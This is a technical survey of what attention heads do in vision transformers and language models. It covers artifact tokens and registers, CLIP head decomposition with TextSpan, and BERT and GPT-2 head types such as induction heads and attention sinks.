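In the label-supervised ViT and CLIP, the scattered patches of high attention form what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns. Most heads in the middle and late layers attend to the same patches, which change from image to image. Walmer and colleagues suggest that scene analysis is complete by these layers, which help form the final decision. As evidence, they compare the features that pass through each attention layer with those that the skip connection carries around it. In CLIP and the label-supervised ViT, the two are similar until about the depth where the patterns begin, then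 become very different. DINO and MoCo v3 show no such change. The features of the two supervised models also keep improving in these layers, which suggests that the layers still do useful work despite their odd attention maps.

Patch size also affects the patterns, which are weaker in models with 32-pixel patches. In CLIP's ViT-B/32, the averages are mostly centred blobs like those of DINO. This model has the same loss and training data as CLIP's ViT-B/16, so the loss alone can't explain the patterns. Walmer and colleagues think the patterns may indicate overfitting, since a model with 32-pixel patches has only 49 patch tokens instead of 196. But it has about as many weights as the 16-pixel version. The patterns may also be weaker because larger patches less often contain only plain background.

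### Overlap with object masks

To measure how well attention follows objects, Walmer and colleagues take a head's CLS attention map and keep the most-attended patches that together hold 60% of the attention. They compare this region with an annotated mask of the object using intersection over union, the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They report only the highest-scoring head in each layer.

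In all the models, this score rises in the early layers and levels off around layers 3 to 6. The best heads of MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT get scores comparable to those of DINO, which is known for heads that attend to objects. The label-supervised ViT and CLIP are also comparable in the early and middle layers, but their scores then fall as the sparse patterns appear. The score stays much higher in CLIP's ViT-B/32, which has weaker patterns. Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and got nearly the same results.

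The ability to find objects therefore does not distinguish image-level from patch-level losses. However, the score reflects only one head per layer, so it can't show how common such heads are. A head that always attended to the middle of the picture would get some overlap, because objects are usually there. If a few scattered patches hold 60% of a head's attention, the region consists only of those patches, even if the remaining attention follows the object perfectly. This threshold may partly explain the late fall in the supervised models.

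Attention from the patch tokens, averaged over all patch queries, produces masks about as good as those from the CLS token. In CLIP, the score for the patch-token masks rises sharply in the last layer.

### Artifact tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), a study of different models, offers a likely explanation for the sparse patterns. The paper reports that LOST, a method that finds objects from a model's features, worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps contained isolated bright spots, or artifacts, mostly in the background. The output vectors of these patches had about ten times the norm (length) of those of other patches. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had such high norms.

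High-norm tokens form on patches that look like their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to test what information these tokens contain. The models could identify a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for a normal patch token and 87.3% for the CLS token. The advantage over normal tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the model takes patches with little information of their own and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

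Darcet and colleagues then added registers, which are extra learned tokens that the model discards at the end. When they trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and DeiT-III with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. In DINOv2, one register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. With four registers, the share of VOC 2007 images in which LOST found an object rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III, but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. The registers have the high norms instead, so the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes registers as moving the attention sink out of the image rather than removing it.

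Attention weights can also mislead. OpenCLIP's artifacts are clearly visible in the keys and queries, but Darcet and colleagues saw no trace of them in the value vectors, even without registers. The heads may therefore attend strongly to these tokens but take little unusual information from them.

Like the sparse patterns, the artifacts appear around the middle of the network, involve a few patches whose positions vary with the image, and occur in models trained on labels or captions but not in DINO. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* found the artifacts in CLIP itself. But Walmer and colleagues did not measure token norms, so it remains an inference that the sparse patterns and the artifacts are the same phenomenon.

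### Which models have high-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues found that DINOv2 had high-norm tokens only in ViT-Large and bigger models, and only after a third of training. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III already had them in ViT-Base. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the study with more model sizes and found high-norm tokens in even smaller models. OpenCLIP's ViT-Base had higher norms than its ViT-Huge. The table combines the two studies.

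| Model | Level of the loss | Sizes with high-norm tokens | Sizes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | Image | Small and larger | None found |
| OpenCLIP | Image | Base and larger | None found |
| DINO | Image | None found | Small, Base |
| DINOv2 | Both | Large, Huge, giant | Tiny, Small, Base |

Neither study tested MoCo v3 or the purely masked models MAE, SimMIM and BEiT, but the table still rules out a simple link between high-norm tokens and whether the loss applies to whole images or to patches. DINO has an image-level loss and no high-norm tokens, while large DINOv2 models have them despite a masked-patch loss. At ViT-Base size, the two models trained on labels or captions have these tokens and the two self-distilled models do not. This split follows the type of supervision, which seemed less important for attention distance.

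DINO's apparent lack of high-norm tokens may also be due to model size. Its released models are ViT-Small and ViT-Base, and DINOv2 has no high-norm tokens at those sizes either. A large DINO model trained for long enough might well develop them.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that artifacts and high norms do not always occur together. In DINOv2's ViT-Large, one patch could dominate the attention map without having an unusually long output vector. Their linear tests mostly support the idea that high-norm tokens hold information about the whole image. In OpenCLIP's ViT-Base, for example, these tokens gave 69.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 59.2% for normal ones. The loss of local information was less consistent. In the same model, the tests identified a high-norm token's exact position slightly more often than a normal token's (8.2% against 6.8%), although the average error was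 larger and the pixels were harder to reconstruct.

### How the artifacts arise

The bright spots in the attention maps originate outside the attention heads. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracked the largest patch-token norm through the layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16. This norm jumps after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and strong attention to high-norm patches appears only after that. Fewer than ten neurons in this feed-forward network are consistently very active on those patches across images.

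To test whether these neurons cause the artifacts, Jiang and colleagues edited their activity while the model ran. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention moved to that patch. Editing random neurons had little effect. They could also move the artifact into an extra blank token outside the image, which then worked much like a trained register. This left OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged at 71.3%. When they set the neurons to zero without providing another place for the artifact, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the model depends on the artifact.

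If the sparse repeating patterns are artifacts of this kind, they do not represent a separate type of head. The same heads, with the same weights, produce much cleaner maps once the artifact is outside the image. Anyone who compares head types in CLIP and DINO without accounting for this will mistake the effect of a few feed-forward neurons for a difference between heads.

Jiang and colleagues explain how a trained model creates the artifacts, but not why training leads to them, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still describe the cause as open. One clue is that, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, outliers do not form in models with a modified softmax or with gates on the attention output, both of which let a head contribute nothing. With an ordinary softmax, the weights must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when information from other tokens is not useful. This constraint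 applies under every loss, as attention sinks in text models also suggest. The training task, model size and training length would then influence whether a model turns patches into sinks in response.

### Groups of heads in DINO

DINO has no such artifacts, so its maps are easier to interpret. Its late heads depend little on the query, but they still differ from one another. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared attention heads with human gaze. They trained 36 small ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers on the same ImageNet images for 300 epochs, half with DINO and half with labels. They showed each model video clips frame by frame, took the patch with the most CLS attention as each head's gaze point, and measured its distance from where people looked in the same clips.

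Only the 12-layer DINO models were as close to typical human gaze as neurotypical adults were, judging each model by its five best heads. The heads in the later layers of these models form three groups. About 20% attend to key points of figures, such as a face or the eyes, 60% to whole figures, and 20% mainly to the background. University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision* reports 144 heads in this analysis. A 12-layer model of this size has only 72 heads, so the sample must combine several trained models, and the groups are less likely to be an accident of one training run.

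All the models were trained on the same images for the same number of epochs, so neither factor can explain the contrast between DINO and label supervision. Differences in augmentation still could, since each method kept its own default recipe. The comparison is also sensitive to artifacts because it reduces each head to its most-attended patch. A single bright background patch could make every head in a supervised model appear to attend to the same place.

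The regions that DINO's heads attend to are also useful for classifying images. In *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) revealed images to a classifier one region at a time, in order of DINO's attention. DINO's attention maps selected more informative regions than models built to predict human gaze, but the classifier used DINO's own features, which may have given its maps an advantage.

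Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, searched all layers for heads that separate objects from the background. For each head, they measured the similarity between every two patches' query vectors, did the same for keys and values, and averaged the three results, rather than using attention maps. For each of 4,000 COCO images, they then sorted the heads into five groups with k-means, a standard clustering method. They labelled the group with the most heads from the last layer as object-centric, because earlier work had found objects most clearly in that layer.

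In a 12-layer DINOv3, four of the 12 heads in the last layer usually fall outside this group, but many heads in the preceding three layers belong to it. These four heads may differ only in degree. In an example picture, two of them miss parts of a man and the other two include much of the background. In a 24-layer model, the heads selected most consistently are all in the last three layers (1, 5 and 10 heads respectively), so they are not spread widely across the network.

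Selecting heads helps with finding objects. TokenCut, a method that locates objects without labels, succeeded on 26.0% of VOC 2007 images when it used the keys of all last-layer heads in DINOv3. It succeeded on 27.5% with only the selected heads from the last layer, and on 30.8% with selected heads from all layers. Part of the gain may come from adding queries and values, which TokenCut normally ignores.

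The evidence that heads come in five distinct types is weaker. The score Rawlekar and colleagues used to choose the number of groups varied only between 1.717 and 1.737 across three to ten groups. The labelling rule also has a built-in bias towards the last layer, which partly explains the high concentration of object-centric heads there.

Rawlekar and colleagues repeated the analysis on MAE's ViT-Base. They again found object-centric heads in many layers and some last-layer heads outside the object-centric group. The similarity maps were much noisier than DINO's, with blurred object boundaries and more background. As in the mask measurements, a reconstruction loss also produced heads that pick out objects. However, the object-centric group was chosen as the one with the most last-layer heads, which assumes that objects are clearest in the last layer. Earlier work had established this for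 DINO, but MAE's last layers contain a wide mixture of heads, so the chosen group may not be the one that best separates objects.

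## What individual heads contribute to the output in CLIP and other vision models

An attention map shows where a head collects information, but not which information it passes on. In CLIP, researchers can directly study what a head passes on, because the image vector is a sum of parts added by individual heads and CLIP's text encoder produces vectors in the same space. They have found late heads that mainly contribute information about one property, such as colour, shape or place. It is harder to tell whether models trained without captions have equally specialised heads, because they have no text encoder of their own.

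### How heads with the same attention map can differ

Multiplying a head's value matrix by its share of the layer's output matrix gives its value-output matrix, which determines what information the head adds to a token. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention map to a router because it sets how much of that information flows from one token to another.

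Suppose two heads both put nearly all their attention on a patch showing a red ball. The patch's vector has one component for redness and another for roundness. If the first head's matrix keeps only the redness and the second head's keeps only the roundness, the heads have nearly identical attention maps but unrelated outputs. The KL divergence between the maps would not reflect this difference.

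Gentile and colleagues study this matrix without running any images through the model. They use singular value decomposition to split it into pairs of directions. Each pair links an input direction that the head responds to with an output direction that it adds to the token, and a number gives the strength of the link. They then describe each output direction as a combination of a few text concepts. For one late head in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the strongest output direction matches "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

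### Splitting CLIP's image vector into a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, introduced the main method for studying head outputs in CLIP. Because every layer adds to the CLS token's running vector, the final vector is the sum of the initial CLS vector, the outputs of all the attention heads and the outputs of all the feed-forward networks. CLIP multiplies this sum by a matrix P to obtain the image vector, and multiplying each term by P gives the same result. The contribution of head h in layer l is

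c(l,h) = Σⱼ a(j) P W xⱼ

where a(j) is the attention from the CLS token to token j, W is the head's value-output matrix, and xⱼ is the vector of token j as it enters the attention layer. CLIP also normalizes the CLS vector before applying P, which is not a linear step. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and standard deviation used for each image and treat them as constants, so the sum still holds.

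Replacing a contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images removes any information about the particular image, so the resulting drop in zero-shot accuracy shows how much that contribution matters. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose name, put into a short caption, has the text vector most similar to the image vector. Replacing all the feed-forward contributions reduced accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% for OpenCLIP's ViT-L and from 70.22% to 67.04% for its ViT-B. Replacing the attention contributions of every layer except the last four also had little effect.

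These tests cover only direct contributions to the final vector. Early layers and feed-forward networks also affect the output indirectly by changing the tokens that later heads use, and the tests leave this effect in place. For example, the feed-forward neurons that create CLIP's artifacts can matter a great deal even if they contribute little directly.

Splitting the same sum by patch instead of by head shows how much each part of the picture contributes to its similarity with a given caption. On a set of ImageNet pictures with object masks, this method classified 75.21% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 65.67% for raw attention. Part of the advantage may come from the object's name, which raw attention does not use.

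### Labelling heads with TextSpan

TextSpan is the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe a head in words. It starts with the head's contributions for many images and a pool of 3,498 short image descriptions, which they generated with ChatGPT and extended by hand-written requests. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. For every description, it takes the dot product of the text vector with the head's contribution for each image.
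2. It selects the description whose dot products vary most between images.
3. It removes that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, so that the next choice has to explain something new.

TextSpan is similar to principal component analysis, except that every direction has to come from a sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues applied it to the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L and named the heads' roles by hand. The table shows four heads with apparent roles and one without. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23.

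| Head | Role | Examples from its top five descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
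| Layer 20, head 5 | Unclear | "Urban nostalgia", "A photo with the letter K" |

For head 7 in layer 22, TextSpan selected descriptions of winter, spring, autumn and summer. Gentile and colleagues, using only the head's weights, matched its strongest output direction to winter scenes. This agreement suggests that the label is not an artifact of the images used, although both methods depend on CLIP's text encoder.

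Replacing each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and averaging out all other terms, left ViT-L with 72.77% accuracy. The descriptions also gave higher accuracy than random vectors at every number of directions tested, from 10 to 60. This comparison is better evidence for the labels than the 72.77% accuracy alone. Each head in ViT-L has value vectors of length 64, so its outputs vary in at most 64 dimensions, and 60 independent directions within that space would retain most of the variation whatever they meant.

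A better test of the labels is to remove heads and check whether the expected ability changes. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which can mislead a classifier when a water bird appears on land. Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads they had labelled as location heads. In ViT-L, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five trials, so much of the gain was specific to the labelled heads. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B, where accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% when the labelled heads were averaged out and to 52.3% when random ones were.

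Many heads have no clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some of these heads may not represent a coherent property, that some may have a clear role only together with other heads, or that the pool of descriptions may lack the right ones.

### Scoring how specialised CLIP's heads are

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, turn TextSpan's descriptions into a score. They examined layers 9 to 12 of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and grouped the descriptions of all the heads by meaning with a clustering algorithm. It found 12 groups, including animals, emotions and photographic styles. They selected five as core attributes: colour, shape, texture, object and location. If p(j) is the fraction of a head's descriptions that fall nearest to group j, its concept entropy is

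H = −Σⱼ p(j) log₂ p(j)

A head scores 0 if all its descriptions concern colour, and 1 if they are split evenly between colour and location. Ma and colleagues call heads with low scores attribute heads, those with high scores generalization heads, and those in between mixed heads. When they adapt CLIP to a new task, they prevent the generalization heads from exchanging information between the original tokens and the newly added ones, to protect what the model has already learned.

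The score doesn't establish that a "generalization head" has a general function, because scattered descriptions may also mean that TextSpan had no suitable description for a specific one. Low scores can also hide differences between a head's descriptions, because each description counts towards its nearest group even if the fit is poor. The descriptions of the example shape head include "Herringbone pattern" and "A polka dot", which could equally belong to a pattern or texture head.

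Four of the example heads, those for objects, shapes, colours and locations, are in layer 12. In the late layers of a CLIP model of this size, most heads attend to the same few patches, producing the sparse repeating patterns described earlier. Together, these findings suggest that CLIP's heads can extract different properties from much the same patches. Confirming this would require comparing the attention maps and outputs of the same heads.

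Without using concept labels, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) separates CLIP's lexical heads, which respond mainly to written words in a picture, from its semantic heads, which respond to visual content. Moving the lexical heads' attention from the patches to the class token helps CLIP recognise an object despite a misleading word written on it. Lexical heads are plausible in a model trained on captions, since captions often repeat words visible in the image, but they could result from the data as much as from the contrastive loss.

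### Head roles in DINO, DINOv2 and DeiT

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi extended the method to models without a text encoder. They split each model's final vector into contributions from heads and feed-forward networks. They trained a separate linear map for each contribution so that the sum of the mapped contributions points in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the same image. The training also pushes each map towards a rotation or reflection, which keeps the relative sizes of a component's features.

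They found that one component often encodes several properties and that many components encode the same one, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. They therefore score every component on each property instead of assigning it a single role. The score measures how closely the component's contribution follows the model's whole output along directions such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern". On this evidence, heads in DINO and DeiT specialise less clearly than the best examples in CLIP.

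The training data may explain part of the difference. When Balasubramanian and colleagues averaged out layers one by one from the last, the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP and DINOv2 quickly fell to zero. The accuracy of DINO and DeiT fell more gradually, reaching zero only after more than half the layers were gone. This redundancy follows the training data (ImageNet for DINO and DeiT, larger collections for CLIP and DINOv2) more closely than the training objective, although the models also differ in other ways.

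### Whether the labels are worse or the heads are

Text labels are native to CLIP, while labels for DINO depend on the learned maps. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested these maps on DeiT, whose classifier provides its own vector for each ImageNet class. For each component, they compared the ten class names TextSpan selected using these vectors with the ten it selected after mapping to CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly. Two random sets of ten from 1,000 classes would share about 1%, so the maps preserve some meaning, but most of the exact labels change. (Some of the mismatches are close alternatives.)

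The preference for rotations does not prevent such errors, because a rotation can turn a direction for shape into one for colour while preserving how strongly a component varies along different directions. Only the requirement that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's vector discourages this. Labels could therefore look more mixed in DINO than in CLIP even if the heads were equally specialised. A useful control would be to map one CLIP model onto another and measure how much less clear its heads' labels become than their native ones.

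In a test that depends less on the labels, Balasubramanian and colleagues used the maps to choose components for a property, then searched for similar images using those components' unmapped outputs. For a handbag with a leopard print, components chosen for pattern retrieved leopards, while those chosen for fabric retrieved other glossy bags. This suggests that the specialisation exists in the models themselves, although the number of components was adjusted for each image.

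They also repeated the Waterbirds experiment, removing ten components associated with location but not with birds. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO, from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT, and from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP. This eliminated about 56% of DINO's errors on this group and 48% of CLIP's. Location and bird type are at least partly separable in DINO, even if its individual heads are hard to label.

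*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) compares heads in CLIP, the captioning model BLIP, a supervised ViT and DINOv2 without using any text. It measures how many dimensions are needed to describe each head's outputs for 80,000 ImageNet images. The outputs have few dimensions in all of these models. The estimate that allows for curved structure rises until about the middle of the network and then falls. The first principal component explains about half of the variation in early heads and about 10% in late ones. These results give no sign that CLIP's heads are unusually simple, although heads with similar dimensions may still have different roles.

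None of these studies of head outputs includes MAE, SimMIM or BEiT, so they can't show whether the wide variety of attention maps in masked models corresponds to a similar variety of outputs.

### The same approach in language models

A language model also has text labels built in, since its final matrix contains one vector for every token it can produce. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors in place of CLIP's image descriptions, with an algorithm very similar to TextSpan. In Mistral-7B, it identified heads associated with politics, nationalities, months and numbers.

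The labels were tested by reversing the sign of selected heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads associated with countries (0.8% of the total) reduced accuracy more on questions whose answer was a country than on other questions. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

They also applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT, which answers questions about images. Reversing 16 heads associated with colour removed nearly all colour words from its captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. These heads belong to the language model that receives the image tokens, not to the vision encoder. The results show that heads with recognisable semantic roles can develop under next-token prediction as well as under CLIP's contrastive loss. They do not show that one type of vision encoder has more of these heads than another.

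### The effect of the attention window

The tokens a head is allowed to attend to can also affect its role. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 32-layer vision encoders together with a small language model, changing only the form of attention in 28 of the layers. For each head, they added up the attention each patch receives from all queries and measured how well this total separates objects from background. Their index, averaged over heads, layers and images, is 0.5 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation, whether objects receive more or less attention than the background.

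| Attention in the 28 layers | Index |
|---|---|
| Separate chunks of 64 tokens | 0.577 |
| Sliding window, tokens in chunk order | 0.588 |
| Sliding window, tokens in row order | 0.600 |
| Full attention | 0.606 |

The four encoders shared the same loss and data, so neither can explain the differences, but each encoder was trained only once. Part of the gap also follows from how the measure is calculated. When attention is limited to chunks of 64 tokens, each of the 64 queries in a chunk distributes a total weight of one, so the average token receives a weight of one in every chunk. A head therefore cannot favour a chunk full of object patches over one full of background, as it could with full attention.

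A higher index does not always mean a better-trained model either. In the full-attention encoder, the index fell from 0.627 after 2,000 training steps to 0.606 after 8,000, while the average score on 20 image tasks rose from 21.48 to 40.92.

He and colleagues also measured released encoders with full attention. SigLIP 2 scored 0.638, DINOv2 0.626 and DINOv3 0.642. These differences are smaller than the gap between chunked and full attention in the controlled experiment. The index measures only attention, not what the heads add to the output.

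## Head types in released causal and masked language models

Causal and masked language models share several head types. BERT and GPT-2 both have heads that attend to the previous token, and in many layers of both models more than half of the attention goes to tokens with little content. The clearest differences follow from the attention mask. Only models that attend in both directions can have heads that attend to the next token, and the attention sinks, where surplus attention collects, are separator tokens in BERT but the first token in GPT-2. In masked diffusion language models, which also attend in both directions, the sinks can move during generation.

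### Early surveys of BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 segments of Wikipedia through BERT-base, which, like ViT-Base, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each segment had at most 128 tokens and contained two consecutive paragraphs, with a CLS token at the start and a separator token (SEP) after each paragraph. They hid no words, unlike in training.

Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. These nine heads are the text counterparts of the offset local heads in vision transformers. Seven of them are in the first six layers.

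Clark and colleagues looked for heads that follow grammar by taking the word that each word attended to most and checking it against annotated newspaper text. They compared this with always choosing the word at a fixed offset.

| Attention from and to | Usual direction in English | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | Right | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | Left | 86.8% | 40.0% |
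| Auxiliary to its main verb | Right | 81.1% | 71.5% |
| Preposition to its object | Right | 76.3% | 34.6% |

The fixed-offset rules show that a head could score well on some grammatical relations just by attending to a fixed position. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, and always choosing the next word scored 70.2%. No single head did well across all relations. The best found 34.5% of them, compared with 26.3% for the next-word rule. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a simple rule-based system.

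Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, classified whole attention maps by appearance. Vertical maps have stripes on CLS and SEP, diagonal maps show attention to the previous or next token, and some maps combine the two. Block maps keep attention within one of two sentences. The remaining maps, called heterogeneous, vary with the input and so might reflect linguistic structure. They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained a small convolutional network to classify the rest, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. Heterogeneous maps made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. The maps came from models fine-tuned for each task, so these shares do not isolate the effect of masked language modeling, although fine-tuning mostly changed the last two layers.

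Two papers give reasons not to infer a head's function from its class. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) weighted attention by the length of the vectors it moves, which reduced attention to special tokens and increased the share of diagonal maps. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured how much each input word contributes to a token at a given layer. The vertical and diagonal patterns faded by this measure because tokens mix information from layer to layer, though nearby words still tended to contribute most.

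### An early survey of GPT-2

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, examined GPT-2 small, a causal model with the same number of layers and heads as BERT-base. They used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences averaging 27.7 tokens and numbered the layers from 0.

Head 11 in layer 4 attends to the previous token almost regardless of the text. As in BERT, a head can score highly for following grammatical relations because of position alone. This head had the highest such score of all heads because 42% of neighbouring word pairs in this corpus are grammatically related.

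Vig and Belinkov also measured attention distance in tokens, excluding attention to the first token. The distance was shortest in layers 2 to 4 and longest in the deepest layers. It was longer in the first two layers than in layers 2 to 4 because many heads in the first two spread attention evenly over the earlier text. Walmer and colleagues found a similar early dip in vision transformers, so the dip does not depend on images or on attention in both directions.

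Several late heads seem suited to predicting the next token. One head in layer 10 attends from the letters of an unfinished acronym to the part of the full name that supplies the next letters. Another, in layer 11, attends from a comma to the place name before it, which helps to predict the state or country that follows. Vig and Belinkov conclude that attention is closely tied to the training objective. Their examples support this, but they did not test a model with a different objective. The comma head would be less useful in a masked model, where the text after the comma is often visible.

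### How induction heads work

Head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 had the longest average attention distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, but its attention was narrowly focused, with one of the lowest entropies. It attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which resembles the behaviour that researchers at Anthropic later named induction.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, both tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make the model more likely to predict that token (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on grammar or meaning. This definition covers both where a head attends and what it outputs, whereas most of the vision types are defined by attention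 maps alone.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In one of their examples, the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the model has to predict the next word:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "sat" attends to "cat". It adds information to the vector of "sat" that the preceding word was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" has a query that matches tokens preceded by "cat". It finds "sat".
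3. The induction head copies information about "sat" to the current position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

After the model produces "sat", the same steps produce "on", "the" and "mat" in turn. The second head depends on information from the first, so this circuit develops in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The circuit also works for words that never occurred together in training.

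Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training and removed individual heads more than 50,000 times. They hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models gave strong causal evidence for this. For large models, the main evidence was that induction heads appear at the same time in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning.

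Later work added causal evidence in larger models, though for a narrower task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters made them predict synthetic sequences no better than chance. The 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but became much worse. Removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

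### Most heads in a larger model are mixtures

Measurements in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) suggest that few heads belong to a single type. Oskin measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a causal model, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He divided each head's attention among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. These shares exclude attention to sinks, which made up about 60% of the raw total.

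Of the remaining attention, 8.1% went to the previous token and 18.1% to the tokens two to eight places back. Content words at least 65 tokens back received 18.4%. The two forms of induction Oskin distinguished received 1.7% each. Only one head came close to performing a single operation, and the median head gave 23% of its non-sink attention to its most common operation. The clean head types in the earlier surveys reappeared only when Oskin merged all the local operations into one family.

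Induction can still be important despite its low share, because novels offer fewer exact repetitions to copy than the synthetic sequences in the removal experiments, and a head can be decisive for a few tokens even if it is idle for most. The census shows that a head's type is often a matter of degree, so the number of "previous-token heads" depends on the threshold. Clark and colleagues counted only heads above 50%.

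### Which head types need later tokens

The surveys of causal models and of BERT used different tests, so the table compares which behaviours researchers found, not how common those behaviours are.

| Behaviour | BERT | Causal models |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to the previous token | Four heads above 50% | Found in GPT-2 and Mistral-7B |
| Attending to the next token | Five heads above 50% | Blocked by the mask |
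| Attending to a grammatical partner on the left | Found, such as objects to verbs | Possible, and some GPT-2 heads do so |
| Attending to a grammatical partner on the right | Found, such as determiners to nouns | Blocked by the mask |
| Induction | Not tested in the 2019 surveys | Found in models of many sizes |
| Main target of surplus attention | SEP, with CLS in early layers | First token |

A causal model can use a grammatical relation that points to the right, but it has to compute the relation at the later word. For example, a noun can attend back to its determiner, but the mask keeps information from the noun out of the determiner's vector. A difference in syntactic heads between BERT and GPT-2 may therefore be only a difference in the direction of attention.

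Induction copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It works under a causal mask because the copied token always comes before the current one. A masked model can use context on both sides of a hidden token. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds heads that do this in small masked diffusion models, which first record the hidden token's left and right neighbours.

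### Surplus attention in BERT and GPT-2

More than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, SEP. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token segment with two separators, the two together would get 1/64 of it. Heads attend more to CLS in the first layers and more to periods and commas in the last layers.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to SEP is a way for a head to do nothing. Heads attend to SEP when their usual function does not apply. For example, in the head that links direct objects to verbs, most non-nouns attend to SEP. From layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to SEP also barely affect the training loss. Clark and colleagues found evidence against another explanation, that SEP collects a summary of the text for other heads to read. In the heads that process it, SEP gives more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other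 SEP, so it gathers little from the words.

In GPT-2, the first token of a sentence receives 57% of all attention, and more than 97% in some heads. A causal mask raises the first token's share even without an attention sink, because early tokens have few others to attend to, but in a 28-token sentence, evenly spread attention would give it only about 14%.

This sink depends on the first token's position, not on which word it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested GPT-2 small on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each. In layers 4 to 11, 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of the input went to the first position. Erasing the first word's embedding but keeping its position embedding left this share nearly unchanged, at 56.1%. Keeping the word but giving it the second token's position embedding reduced the share to 1.7%.

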